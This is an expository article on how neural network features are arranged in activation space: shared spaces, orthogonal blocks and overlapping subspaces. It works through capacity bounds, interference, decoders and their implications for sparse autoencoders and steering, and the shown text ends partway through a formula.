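# Do neural network features share one space or occupy many subspaces? Capacity, simultaneous activity and the evidence

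## Features, subspaces and three possible arrangements

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes a new list to the next layer. The list a layer produces for one input is its activation vector. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) calls each entry of the list a neuron and the space of all such vectors the activation space. A layer with d neurons has an activation space of d dimensions.

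A language model can use those d numbers to track many properties of a text, such as whether it is in French or mentions a dog. Researchers call these properties features. A layer can hold more than d features if only a few are present in any one input, which leaves open how they are arranged. All the features might share the whole space, each family of features might have its own separate subspace, or the families' subspaces might overlap. The arrangement affects how many features fit, how many can be present at once before they can no longer be read accurately, and how editing one changes the others.

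### The residual stream

Much of the evidence about layout comes from transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector per token position through all its layers. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear map and adds its output to it. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

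A subspace is the set of all vectors that one can make by scaling and adding a few given vectors, such as a line or plane through the origin. An attention head, the component that moves information between token positions, often works in only 64 or 128 dimensions, while the stream of a large model can have tens of thousands. Two heads can therefore easily write to separate subspaces without interfering with each other. But halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, which creates pressure to use every dimension for several purposes.

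### Features as directions

In the simplest account, each feature i has a direction w_i, a vector of length 1 in activation space, and a value f_i, which is zero when the feature is absent. The activation vector h is the weighted sum of the directions:

h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + … + f_m w_m = Σ f_i w_i

The layer stores m features, and k, their simultaneous activity, is the number with a non-zero value on a given input. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use the same model in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, but with the letters d and m swapped. Only the step from feature values to activations has to be linear. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that the features themselves are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input.

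This additive model is an assumption, known in its general form as the linear representation hypothesis. A strong version holds that all the features a network uses are linear directions, and a weak version holds that some are. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, collect several counterexamples to the strong version, including language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version almost certainly false for transformer language models, but finds that linear directions approximate some features well enough to be useful. The weak version is so loose that hardly any result could refute it, and Lee and colleagues find that much of the literature takes it as a premise for its methods.

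Whether a network appears to represent a property linearly also depends on how the property is defined. In a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes (linear maps fitted to predict a property from activations) classified stones as black or white with only 62–75% accuracy, but probes trained to classify them as the current player's or the opponent's reached 99%.

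All the reasoning about capacity and overlap depends on the additive model holding, at least roughly, for the layer in question. The model can still hold when some features are circular. For example, a day of the week can be represented by a point on a circle in a plane instead of a length along a line, and the activation vector can still be a sum of such contributions.

### Overlap, interference and superposition

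To read a feature back, the obvious move is to measure how far h extends along its direction. The inner product does this: multiply two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. For two vectors of length 1 it is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular (orthogonal) and −1 if they are opposite. Applied to the additive model it gives

⟨w_i, h⟩ = f_i + Σ_{j≠i} f_j ⟨w_i, w_j⟩

The first term is the value to be read. The rest is interference, the error caused by other active features whose directions overlap with w_i. A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually orthogonal directions, so some overlap is unavoidable when there are more features than dimensions. Superposition means storing features along overlapping directions from which their values can still be read. The definition requires readable values because overlapping directions store nothing useful if no procedure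 can recover the values.

*Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity, in which a neuron responds to several unrelated things. The two are easy to confuse because polysemanticity is more visible. If two features lie along the two neuron axes of a plane, rotating both directions by 45° makes each neuron respond to both features. The directions are still orthogonal, though, and rotating them back fully recovers both features. The crowding that matters here is between feature directions, regardless of how individual neurons respond.

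How much error interference causes depends on the decoder, the procedure that turns an activation vector h back into feature values. A linear decoder only takes inner products with fixed directions. A thresholded decoder also discards readings below some level. The usual example is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. A winner-take-all decoder keeps only the largest reading in a group, and sparse optimisation searches for a small set of features whose weighted sum reproduces h.

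Three features in a plane are enough to see the whole problem. Put their directions at 120° to one another, like the spokes of a three-spoked wheel:

w_1 = (1, 0), w_2 = (−1/2, √3/2), w_3 = (−1/2, −√3/2)

Any two of these have an inner product of −1/2. Suppose the values are never negative and only the first feature is active, with value t. The three readings are t, −t/2 and −t/2. The ReLU turns them into t, 0 and 0, which recovers all three feature values exactly for every t, even though h has only two dimensions. If all three features are active with the same value, the vectors cancel and h is zero, as it is when no feature is active. Shi and colleagues note that no decoder can tell these two cases apart.

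If two features are active and both have the value 1, the readings are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so the ReLU finds the right pair but halves the values. If the values are 1 and 0.3, the weaker feature's reading is −0.2, which the ReLU sets to zero. Ivanitskiy and colleagues use the same three spokes as red, green and blue, and observe that a point in the plane fixes the colour uniquely as long as at most two primaries are present. A decoder that knew at most two features were active could therefore recover both values exactly. If all three primaries can be present, different colours can land on the same point, as do a dark red with values (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon with values (1, 2/3, 2/3).

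A layer's capacity is the number of features that it can store and that a given decoder can read back with a given accuracy. This number also depends on how many features are active at once. The claim that a layer "can hold m features" therefore means little unless it specifies the decoder, the accuracy and the number of features active at once.

### Three ways to lay features out

In a shared space, any feature's direction may use all d dimensions. The features are like pins stuck in a ball at every angle. In two or three dimensions the pins soon crowd each other, but a high-dimensional space has enormous numbers of nearly perpendicular directions. Each active feature then adds a little noise to the reading of nearly every other feature. This noise is harmless when few features are active but overwhelms the signal when many are. The formulas appear later, with the count of how many features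 fit.

Orthogonal blocks divide the space into rooms with solid walls. There are B blocks of r = d/B dimensions each, every direction in one block is perpendicular to every direction in the others, and each feature lives inside a single block. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, give a picture with two unequal blocks in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form the 120° triangle in a plane, and heads and tails point in opposite directions along a third axis:

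| Feature | Direction |
|---|---|
| Rock | (1/2, √3/2, 0) |
| Paper | (1/2, −√3/2, 0) |
| Scissors | (−1, 0, 0) |
| Heads | (0, 0, 1) |
| Tails | (0, 0, −1) |

An input with paper and heads gives h = (1/2, −√3/2, 1). The five readings, in the order of the table, are −1/2, 1, −1/2, 1 and −1, and the ReLU returns paper and heads with their exact values. Five features fit into three dimensions, and two are active at once without error. This works because each block has only one active feature. If rock and paper were both active, they would distort each other's readings as before, but the coin's reading would still be correct.

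With overlapping subspaces, each group of features has its own low-dimensional subspace, but the subspaces are not perpendicular to one another. Suppose the coin axis is tilted towards the plane of the throws, so that heads points along (0.6, 0, 0.8) and tails the opposite way. The reading for heads now depends on the throw: it is 1.3 next to rock or paper and 0.4 next to scissors, where it should be 1 each time. Reading the coin along (0, 0, 1.25) instead of along its own direction corrects this, giving exactly 1 for heads and 0 for every throw. This works because a plane and a line together need three dimensions and three are available. Once the dimensions of all the subspaces add up to more than d, no set of linear readouts can isolate every group.

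The attraction of the leaning walls is number. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for at most 100 orthogonal blocks of ten dimensions, but for far more ten-dimensional subspaces that merely lean away from each other. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) writes the idea as a version of the additive model,

h = Σ_{g∈S} z_g D_g + ε

where S is the small set of groups present in the input, D_g is a frame of perpendicular directions that span group g's subspace, z_g is a position inside that subspace and ε is whatever remains. As written, the formula sets no condition on how the subspaces of different groups lie to one another, so orthogonal blocks are a special case. (A single block with r = d, in turn, is just the shared space.) The contents of a subspace can also be richer than a list of features. *Circuits in Superposition*, an essay on packing many small networks into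 one large one, gives each small network a subspace that is rarely active, and its construction does not require sparse or linear representations inside that subspace.

### Which features are active, and where they point

Which features are active together and where their directions lie are separate questions that are easy to confuse. The first is about the data, and someone who knew the features could answer it by counting how often they occur together in a large body of text, without looking inside the network. The second is about the network, and could be answered from the directions alone by taking their inner products, without running any inputs.

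In the data, a low k is also a weaker property than exclusivity. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) calls features mutually exclusive if at most one of them occurs at a time, and calls a set of such features an exclusive group. For example, features for each possible previous token form an exclusive group, as do features for whether the subject of a sentence is Alice or Bob. An exclusive group of 100 features, one of them always active, has an average k of 1. So do 100 independent features that are each active on 1% of inputs, but two or more of these are active together on about 26% of inputs.

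Mutually exclusive features can still have perpendicular directions. A network with dimensions to spare could give rock, paper and scissors an axis each, even though a player throws only one at a time. Huang and Hahn argue that training should link exclusivity to geometry. Features that often occur together interfere if they overlap, which favours perpendicular directions, while exclusive features can overlap with little interference. Each exclusive group would then occupy its own subspace. This prediction is plausible but needs testing on trained networks.

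Inferring something about the data or about meaning from geometry is even less reliable. Ivanov and colleagues describe two reasons why features might share dimensions. Features for marine biology and abstract algebra may overlap only because the two topics almost never appear in the same text, which lets the network save dimensions. The days of the week may share a subspace because the network uses their cyclic order. Finding features in a common plane does not establish which reason applies.

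Whether two features are perpendicular depends on the choice of inner product. Elhage and colleagues note in *Toy Models* that one can apply any invertible linear map to a word embedding, and the inverse map to the weights that read it, without changing the network's behaviour. Such a map can be a stretch or shear, which, unlike a rotation, does not preserve inner products. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) therefore treats the overlap between features as relative to this choice, and any claim to have found orthogonal blocks depends on it too.

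### Why the layout matters for dictionaries and edits

Researchers have to estimate a trained language model's features, usually with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation vector from a few of them. The dictionary is a flat list, so in the game example, a perfect SAE would return five vectors without indicating that three of them form a family. This loss is mild with only five vectors, because anyone can sort them into two groups by taking their inner products. It is more serious when the SAE has split a single feature into pieces. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) uses a helix to show this. One quantity varies along the curve, but an SAE represents it with many separate features, each covering a short arc, and researchers then have to work out that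 those features belong together.

Block-sparse featurizers instead switch whole groups of directions on and off, so one three-dimensional block can hold the entire helix. They suit a network whose features come in low-dimensional groups. If the features are unrelated directions in one shared space, these featurizers impose groups that the network doesn't have, and a flat list is the right description.

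Interference between features matters more when researchers edit h. Steering, a common edit, adds a multiple of some direction to h to strengthen a feature. In the orthogonal layout, adding an amount a of rock lowers the readings of paper and scissors by a/2 each and leaves the coin unchanged. With the tilted axis, the same edit also raises heads by 0.3a. In a shared space, it could shift thousands of features slightly. Ivanov and colleagues connect such interference with the unintended side effects that researchers often see when they steer language models.

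Subspace patching is a more targeted edit that replaces only the part of h in a chosen subspace with the corresponding part from another input. The experimenter then measures how the network's output changes. For example, an experimenter could start from paper and heads and patch in the game plane from an input with rock and tails. With orthogonal blocks, the result is exactly rock and heads, so only the throw changes. With the tilted axis, part of the coin lies in the game plane, so the patch changes that part too. The readings for a genuine rock-and-heads vector would be 1.3 on both features, but those for the patched vector are 0.70 for rock and 0.58 for heads. An experimenter who assumed orthogonal blocks would attribute the whole change in the network's output to the throw, when some of it came from the coin.

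## How many features one shared space can hold

Neuroscientists encountered the trade-off between storing many items and representing several at once long before language models existed. In a local code, each thing the brain can recognise has its own neuron. Ivanitskiy and colleagues recall that the best-known example, the "grandmother cell", began as a joke, and that the real neuron known for responding to Jennifer Aniston also responded to her *Friends* co-star Lisa Kudrow. A dense code represents each item with a pattern across all the neurons. A sparse code lies between the two, with a few neurons active for each item and each neuron helping to represent many items.

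Two studies made sparse codes central to the study of vision. In 1990 Peter Földiák described a network in which units that tend to fire together learn to inhibit one another, so that each input activates only a few. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a model to rebuild patches of natural images from a few active elements. The model learned small oriented edges, much like those that cells in the primary visual cortex respond to. The sparse autoencoders that researchers now fit to language models developed from this idea.

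### Why a dense code can show only one thing

*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) compares such codes using coloured shapes, an example borrowed from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. Suppose there are four colours and four shapes, making 16 objects, and each neuron is either on or off.

| Code | Neurons | Neurons on for one object |
|---|---|---|
| Local: one neuron per object | 16 | 1 |
| Semi-local: one neuron per colour and one per shape | 8 | 2 |
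| Dense: one on/off pattern per object | 4 | 0 to 4 |

The dense code uses the fewest neurons, since four neurons have exactly 16 patterns. But if a red circle is 0011 and a blue square is 0101, switching on the neurons for both gives 0111, which already belongs to a third object. The local code can show any set of the 16 objects at once. The semi-local code identifies a single object correctly, but a red circle with a blue square switches on the same four neurons as a red square with a blue circle.

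The codes also differ in what the next layer can do with them. With the local code, a single neuron can pick out black circles and white triangles while ignoring black triangles and white circles, by weighting the right inputs. A single neuron can't do this with the semi-local code, because the two wanted objects together use the same four neurons as the two unwanted ones. The weighted sums for each pair therefore add up to the same total, so no threshold can have both wanted sums above it and both unwanted sums below it.

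Olah distinguishes superposition from composition, in which independent features such as green and square combine to describe an object. People conflate the two under the name "distributed representation". Olah argues that they compete, because d on/off neurons have only 2^d patterns. Features that can combine freely need a pattern for every combination, so at most d of them fit. If only one item is ever present, up to 2^d items fit, though reading them requires a nonlinear decoder.

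Sparse features make a compromise possible. If large numbers of features are never active at once, the patterns that would have represented those combinations can represent other features. Thorpe's remaining code is a small example, in which the colours share neurons with one another and so do the shapes. The quality of the compromise across a whole layer depends on the geometry of its directions.

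### The limit for random directions

The simplest shared space to analyse is one with random feature directions. A coin flip sets each of a direction's d entries to +1/√d or −1/√d, so every direction has length 1. The inner product of two directions is a sum of d terms, each equally likely to be +1/d or −1/d, so the terms mostly cancel. The sum has mean 0 and variance d × 1/d² = 1/d, so its typical size is about 1/√d, and it can be positive or negative. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, that size is 1/64, or about 0.016.

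Now switch on k features, each with the value 1, and read a feature that is off. Its reading should be 0, but it is the sum of k overlaps. These have random signs, so their variances add and the total has variance k/d. The typical noise is then

√(k/d)

which grows with the square root of the number of active features. A feature that is on gets a reading of 1 plus noise of nearly the same size, from the other k − 1.

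Suppose the decoder reports a feature as present when its reading is above 1/2. It makes a mistake whenever the noise on a reading passes 1/2 in the wrong direction. That is unlikely for any one feature, but the decoder takes m readings and all of them have to be right. The noise is a sum of many small independent terms, so it follows a bell curve, and the chance that it exceeds some level t is roughly exp(−t²d/2k). Among m readings, the expected number above t is m times this. It drops to 1 when

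t = √(2k ln m / d)

This is about how large the largest of the m noises will be. To keep it below 1/2, square both sides and rearrange:

2k ln m / d < 1/4, so k < d / (8 ln m)

Take d = 4,096 and a million features. The natural logarithm of a million is 13.8, so k has to stay below 4,096/110.5, which is about 37. (How this compares with the numbers in real language models is a matter for a later section.)

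The number of features stored in a shared space has little effect on k, the number that can be active at once, because it enters only through its logarithm. Increasing the stored features from a million to a billion lowers k from 37 to 24, while reducing them to ten thousand raises it to 55. The number of dimensions, d, matters much more because doubling d doubles k.

The limit is soft. A closer calculation with the bell curve gives an expected 0.07 or so false readings per input at k = 37, so roughly one input in 14 would seem to contain a feature that is absent. This rate drops fast as k falls below the limit, and errors soon appear on nearly every input as k rises above it.

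### Where the formula fails

For 100 features in 100 dimensions, the formula allows 100/(8 ln 100) = 2.7 active features. That looks far too low, because if each feature had its own axis, all 100 could be active with no error.

The formula assumes random directions, but when m ≤ d there is room to make them all perpendicular, so it doesn't apply. It also assumes that the decoder reads each feature along that feature's own direction. A hundred random directions in 100 dimensions are almost certainly linearly independent, so the inverse of the linear map that stored the features would recover every value exactly.

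Careful placement has little advantage over random placement once features far outnumber dimensions. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound of m(m − d)/d on the sum of squared overlaps over all ordered pairs of m directions of length 1 in d dimensions. Dividing by the number of pairs gives the smallest possible average squared overlap, and its square root gives the best typical overlap. With 100 dimensions, this is 0 for 100 features, 0.071 for 200 and 0.095 for 1,000, against 0.1 for random directions. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, the best possible and random values differ by only about 0.2%, so assuming random directions barely affects the average overlap in the case that matters for language models.

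The formula can greatly underestimate how many features can be active at once in small, well-built arrangements. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate their theory with 50 features in 25 dimensions, arranged as an equiangular tight frame, so that the overlap between every pair has a size of exactly 1/7. Random directions would typically overlap by 1/5, and the formula would not allow even one active feature. In the illustration, six features are active, and a thresholded decoder identifies exactly those six.

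### Losing the grades

So far a feature has been either on or off. Many properties come in degrees, though, and a shared space with many active features can't keep them apart. To tell L evenly spaced levels between 0 and 1, the decoder needs every reading to be within half a step of the truth, which is 1/(2(L − 1)). Putting this in place of 1/2 in the derivation gives

k < d / (8 (L − 1)² ln m)

In the example, two levels allow 37 active features, three levels allow 9, four allow 4 and six allow 1. A shared space near its limit can therefore carry little more than a list of which features are present.

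Unequal feature values cause a related problem, because the noise depends on the sum of the squared values, which equals k only if every active feature has the value 1. One feature with the value 6 makes as much noise as 36 features with the value 1, so a few strong features can hide many weak ones. Rescaling the whole activation vector doesn't help, because it scales signal and noise equally. Vompa (2026) points out in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* that this also holds for the normalisation step that many language models apply to the residual stream.

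### When every pattern has to work

The limit of 37 is based on treating the overlaps as having random signs, so that they mostly cancel. For some sets of active features they don't cancel, and a designer who wants a guarantee for every input has to allow for those sets.

In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) work out how many dimensions a layer needs to guarantee that one fixed linear map can read all m features to within an error ε, for every input with at most k active features whose values lie between −1 and 1. They distinguish linear representation, which is the additive model, from linear accessibility, which means that a linear map can read the values back. The two are often conflated, but accessibility matters because the next layer starts with a linear map.

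Their upper bound comes from a simple worst case. If no two directions overlap by more than μ, then k active features can disturb a reading by at most kμ, which happens when all the overlaps have their largest size and the same sign. It is enough to have μ = ε/k. Random directions achieve a largest overlap of μ once d is of order (ln m)/μ², and substituting ε/k for μ gives

d of order k² ln m / ε²

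When k features are active at once, their total noise grows like √k if the individual noise terms have random signs, and like k if they all have the same sign. The number of dimensions needed grows with the square of the total noise, so it grows like k in the first case and like k² in the second.

The example has about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs of directions. The typical overlap is 0.016, but with so many pairs, the largest is about 0.12. Four overlaps of that size add up to just under 1/2, and five exceed it. So the guarantee covers only about 4 active features, compared with 37 for typical patterns.

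Four is somewhat pessimistic, since no single feature has several overlaps as large as the largest in the collection. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an exact test for on/off features read by a ReLU with the best possible thresholds. The test adds each feature's k largest positive overlaps with other features to the sizes of its k − 1 largest negative ones. If every total is less than 1, every pattern of up to k active features is readable. Otherwise, some pattern fails. By a bell-curve estimate, a typical feature in the example passes at k = 7 and fails at k = 8. The true worst-case limit is therefore from 4 to 7.

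Would a cleverer arrangement avoid the k²? Garg and colleagues show that it would save at most logarithmic factors. Their lower bound says that d must be at least of order

(k² / log k) × log(m/k)

even if the decoder may read each feature along a direction different from the one that stores it. The proof runs by contradiction, and each step is short:

1. List how strongly the readout for each feature i responds to each feature j. This gives an m × m table with values near 1 on the diagonal. Because everything passes through d dimensions, the table has rank at most d.
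2. A theorem of Noga Alon says that a table with ones on the diagonal and only small numbers elsewhere must have high rank. If d is too small, any sufficiently large set of features therefore contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k.
3. If every large set contains such a pair, there must be a great many pairs. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and lines, turns this into a count: some readout responds by more than ε/k to at least 2k other features.
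4. At least k of those 2k responses have the same sign. Switch on exactly these k features, and the error exceeds ε.

Adding a bias and a ReLU to the readout doesn't help either. Garg and colleagues prove that just deciding whether an on/off feature is present takes the same order of dimensions. A ReLU never reverses the order of two readings, so if a threshold separates "present" from "absent" after the ReLU, another threshold separates them before it.

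A ReLU can greatly improve the average accuracy of the values, but it can't change how d must grow with k if every pattern is to work. With the three spokes in the plane, the values were wrong without the ReLU and exact with it. Shi and colleagues have a smaller example, with two features pointing in opposite directions along a line. If each is active independently on 1% of inputs, the best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance, while a ReLU explains 99%.

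As with the tilted coin axis, feature directions may overlap as long as each feature's readout is nearly perpendicular to the directions of the other features. Garg and colleagues construct a layer in which all the feature directions point almost the same way and all the readouts point almost the same way, yet every feature is still readable with the usual k² log m dimensions. They add one large vector to all the feature directions and a different large vector, nearly perpendicular to the first, to all the readouts. This construction no longer works if the feature directions and readouts must all have lengths close to 1. Still, finding strongly overlapping directions in a network isn't enough to show that the features interfere.

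### When nearly every pattern is enough

A network rarely meets the worst pattern for its directions. Vompa proves a guarantee for the more ordinary case, in which one fixes the set of active features first and then draws the directions at random. With no other noise in the activations, an allowed error of 1/2 and a chance δ that some reading fails, the result is

d ≥ 8k ln(2m/δ)

This is the earlier rough formula, including the factor of 8, with an allowance for the risk of failure. For a 99% chance that all one million readings are right, the example supports 26 active features instead of 37. The number of dimensions needed grows with k log m, with no squared term.

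Vompa also tested the theory in simulations with up to 24 active features, 4,096 stored features and 512 dimensions, running 40,000 trials for each setting. A bell-curve estimate of the failure rate, similar to the derivation above, approached the measured rate as failures became rare. This supports using the simple formula for random directions, but it is not evidence about trained networks, and Vompa calls the link to language models speculative.

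Ivanitskiy and colleagues derive a bound of similar order, d/log m, for a ReLU readout when each feature is active at random. Its leading term is again d/(8 ln m), with an allowance for failure, but they subtract a penalty for the largest overlap between any two directions. For random directions in the example, the penalty is larger than the leading term, so the theorem gives no guarantee. The bound is useful for arrangements with more even overlaps.

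Fixing the pattern before drawing the directions assumes that which features are active together does not depend on their directions. The bad patterns then almost never occur. In the example, eight well-chosen features can push the reading of a typical absent feature over 1/2, but eight features picked at random would do so less than once in 10²⁸ tries.

The assumption could fail in either direction in a trained network. Huang and Hahn argue that training should push apart features that often occur together, which would make the usual patterns easier to read than random ones. Vompa mentions the opposite arrangement, in which "Christmas" and "December" might have similar directions, so that each strengthens the reading of the other. This helps with ordinary text but hurts with "Christmas in July". Someone trying to break a network can also search for the bad patterns deliberately, and Shi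 and colleagues list vulnerability to such attacks among the things that superposition might explain. The figures 4 and 37 are therefore answers to different questions, and neither is the layer's single capacity. Finding out which is closer to the truth requires measuring which features occur together.

### Decoders that look at all the features together

All these readouts treat each feature separately. Sparse optimisation can do better by looking for a small set of features that together explain the whole activation vector. This problem is studied in compressed sensing, a field founded in the 2000s by Emmanuel Candès, Terence Tao, David Donoho and others. Its standard method, basis pursuit, considers only lists of feature values that would produce the observed vector h exactly, and finds the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. This favours lists with few non-zero entries. For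 suitable directions, including random ones, basis pursuit exactly recovers every pattern of up to k active features when d is of order k log(m/k).

| Decoder | What the guarantee covers | Order of d |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse optimisation | Exact values, every pattern | k log(m/k) |
| One linear map | Small error, one fixed pattern with high probability | k log m |
| One linear map | Small error, every pattern | from (k²/log k) log(m/k) to k² log m |

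Sparse optimisation thus needs about as many dimensions to cover every pattern as a linear map needs to cover most of them. Doubling k roughly doubles the number of dimensions sparse optimisation needs, but nearly quadruples the number a linear map needs to cover every pattern. A decoder that also uses the fact that active features come in groups can work with even fewer dimensions, which matters for the block layout. The directions have to satisfy a condition, usually that any combination of a few of them keeps close to its expected length. Spreading them out evenly isn't enough, as the three spokes in the plane showed.

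Information capacity is not what limits the number of features. There are about 2⁵⁹⁴ ways to choose 37 features from a million, so 594 on/off neurons could give each choice its own pattern, far fewer than the 4,096 dimensions of the example. But reading such a dense code for whole combinations would take something like an enormous look-up table. A layer could also store a list of the active features' index numbers and values, which takes a number of entries proportional to k. Vompa explains that this would be fragile, because a small error in an index number points to an unrelated feature, while a small error in a sum of directions changes the readings only a little. Such a list would also be very hard to learn by gradient descent, which works through small adjustments.

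A network can't run basis pursuit in a single layer, but it might approximate something like it over several. One way, called matching pursuit, is to find the strongest feature, subtract its contribution from the vector and repeat, so that its interference is gone before the decoder looks for weaker features. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can implement related iterative decoders, which would let them store features more densely than any linear readout could decode.

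If they do so, an ordinary sparse autoencoder will miss some of their features, because it reads each one with a single linear map followed by a threshold. Vompa compared an ordinary autoencoder with two iterative ones on a layer of Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters, allowing each autoencoder 32 active features. He replaced the layer's activations with each reconstruction and measured the increase in the model's text-prediction loss. The loss rose by 0.100 with the ordinary autoencoder and by 0.041 with matching pursuit, one of the iterative methods. The other iterative method, which adjusts all its estimates at once and then keeps the largest, did no better than the ordinary autoencoder after 4 rounds and worse after 16, when the loss rose by 0.132. On CLIP, an image model, both iterative methods clearly beat the ordinary autoencoder.

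These results are at best weak evidence of hidden features. If the ordinary autoencoder's only problem were that it reads features linearly, both iterative methods should have helped on the language model. Vompa's explanation is that the model's activations contain a few extremely large values, which matching pursuit removes first.

### Storing features and computing new ones

A layer also has to compute new features for the next layer to use, and this takes far more neurons than storing existing ones. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) studies networks that receive on/off features in superposition and output new ones, also in superposition. In its main example, each new feature is the AND of two old ones, such as "is in French" and "mentions a dog".

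A network with d neurons can compute at most about d²/log d new features. It can store many more, because the number of stored features can grow exponentially with d when few are active at once. Storing a feature requires a direction, which can be chosen at random, but computing one requires the network's parameters to specify which old features it depends on. Specifying m′ new features in a given order takes about m′ log m′ bits. A network with a fixed number of layers and fixed precision can hold a number of bits proportional to d², which gives the limit on computed features.

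With d = 4,096, one square weight matrix has 16.8 million entries. Specifying a million ANDs takes at least 18 million bits, which a few such matrices could hold. Specifying a billion ANDs would take 28 billion bits, or about 1,700 matrices at one bit per entry, even though 4,096 dimensions could store a billion features with about 24 active at once.

The bound is nearly tight, because Adler and Shavit construct a network that computes m′ ANDs without error using about √m′ × log m′ neurons when at most two input features are active. But the bound applies to an architecture that can be set up to compute *any* list of ANDs of the given length. Shi and colleagues point out that a single fixed task can need far fewer neurons. For example, computing the AND of every pair of m features is a task with a short description, and it takes only about √m neurons, apart from logarithmic factors and for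 a fixed number of active features, even though there are about m²/2 pairs.

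## What changes when the space is split into blocks

Splitting activation space into B orthogonal blocks stops features in one block from interfering with features in another. Each block is then a smaller shared space with r = d/B dimensions, so the limit for random directions, k < d/(8 ln m), applies to each block separately. The figures below are derived from that rule of thumb, not taken from a published theorem or measured on a network.

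### The limit, one block at a time

Suppose that exactly one feature is active in each block, with the value 1, and that the decoder reports a feature when its reading is above 1/2. Inside a block, r takes the place of d and 1 takes the place of k, so the number of features n in the block must satisfy 1 < r/(8 ln n). This rearranges to n < exp(r/8), and B such blocks hold about

m = B exp(r/8) = B exp(d/(8B))

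features, with B of them active at once. Solving the same limit for m in one shared space gives exp(d/(8k)). With d = 4,096, the two layouts compare as follows.

| Active at once | Dimensions per block | Features per block | Features in all blocks | Features in one shared space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 128 | 8.9 million | 284 million | 8.9 million |
| 64 | 64 | about 3,000 | 191,000 | about 3,000 |

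The basic trade-off between the number of active features, k, and the logarithm of the number stored, m, is the same in both layouts. In the shared space ln m = d/(8k), and in the blocks ln(m/B) = d/(8B), so doubling the number of active features halves the logarithm in each equation. Going from 32 to 64 active features reduces the number that can be stored by a factor of about 3,000 in the shared space and about 1,500 in the blocks.

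The remaining factor of B makes blocks appear 32 or 64 times better at the same k. With a threshold decoder, most of this apparent gain comes from how the rule of thumb counts false readings. The rule fills a space until the expected number of false readings is about one, which allows about one in the whole layer when the space is shared but about one in each block when it is split.

When k = B, a single reading is equally noisy in both layouts. In the shared space, k active features give a noise variance of k/d. In a block, one active feature in r dimensions gives a variance of 1/r, which equals B/d. Each reading is therefore equally likely to fail in either layout, but the blocks have 284 million readings and the shared space has 8.9 million, so the blocks produce 32 times as many failures. The closer bell-curve calculation gives about 2.2 false readings per input for the 32 full blocks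 and 0.07 for the shared space. With 64 blocks, the figures are 6 and 0.09. If the blocks have to meet the same standard as the shared space, about one false reading in the whole layer by the rough rule, the factor of B disappears and both layouts store exp(d/(8B)) features.

With 64 active features, random directions in a shared space do worse than a separate axis for each feature, because 3,000 is less than the number of dimensions.

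So knowing that each block has one active feature adds storage only if it changes which patterns the layer must handle or how the decoder works.

### Every allowed pattern

Blocks are much better than a shared space when every allowed pattern of active features has to work. In a shared space, the interference from all k active features can add up in one reading, so the number of dimensions needed grows like k².

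With one active feature per block, a reading picks up interference from at most one other feature, so there is nothing to add up. Every allowed pattern is readable as long as no two features in the same block overlap by more than 1/2. By the rough rule, a random pair exceeds this with a chance of about exp(−r/8). There are about Bn²/2 pairs that share a block, so the expected number of bad pairs falls to 1 when

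n = √(2/B) exp(r/16)

For 32 blocks of 128 dimensions, this gives about 745 features per block and 24,000 in total. The layer can then represent any allowed combination of 32 features. A shared space with the same number of random directions could guarantee all patterns only up to nine active features, according to a bell-curve estimate based on Ivanitskiy and colleagues' exact test.

This is consistent with the lower bound of Garg and colleagues, whose proof uses a pattern in which k features that all interfere with one reading are active at once. In a block layout those features all lie in the same block, so assuming one active feature per block excludes that pattern. The guarantee needs a number of dimensions proportional to B ln n instead of k², but it covers far fewer patterns.

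### Taking the largest reading in each block

The threshold of 1/2 comes from the shared space, where noise lowers the readings of active features and raises those of absent ones. In a block with one active feature, nothing lowers that feature's reading, so it is exactly 1, and every other reading in the block is below 1. The threshold can therefore be raised to 0.71 without missing the active feature. This doubles the exponent, so a block of 128 dimensions could hold about exp(32), or 79 trillion, random features instead of 8.9 million.

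A winner-take-all decoder keeps only the largest reading in each block. If a block's one active feature has the value t, its reading is t, and a feature that overlaps with it by c reads ct. As long as the features' directions differ, c is below 1 and the active feature has the largest reading, however many features the block holds. That reading is also the feature's exact value, so the layer keeps the graded values that a crowded shared space loses. A fixed threshold can't reliably pick out the active feature when values vary. If the active feature has the value 3, a feature with an overlap of only 0.2 reads 0.6 and passes a threshold of 1/2.

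Strong features also stop hiding weak ones in other blocks, because a feature makes no noise outside its own block.

An extreme design shows how far this goes. Split 4,096 dimensions into 2,048 planes and put 500 features in each plane, evenly spaced around a circle. The layer then stores just over a million features, and 2,048 of them can be active at once, where the shared space managed 37. The price is precision. The decoder picks the wrong feature when noise moves the vector more than half the distance towards a neighbour's vector, and this half-distance is

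t √((1 − c)/2)

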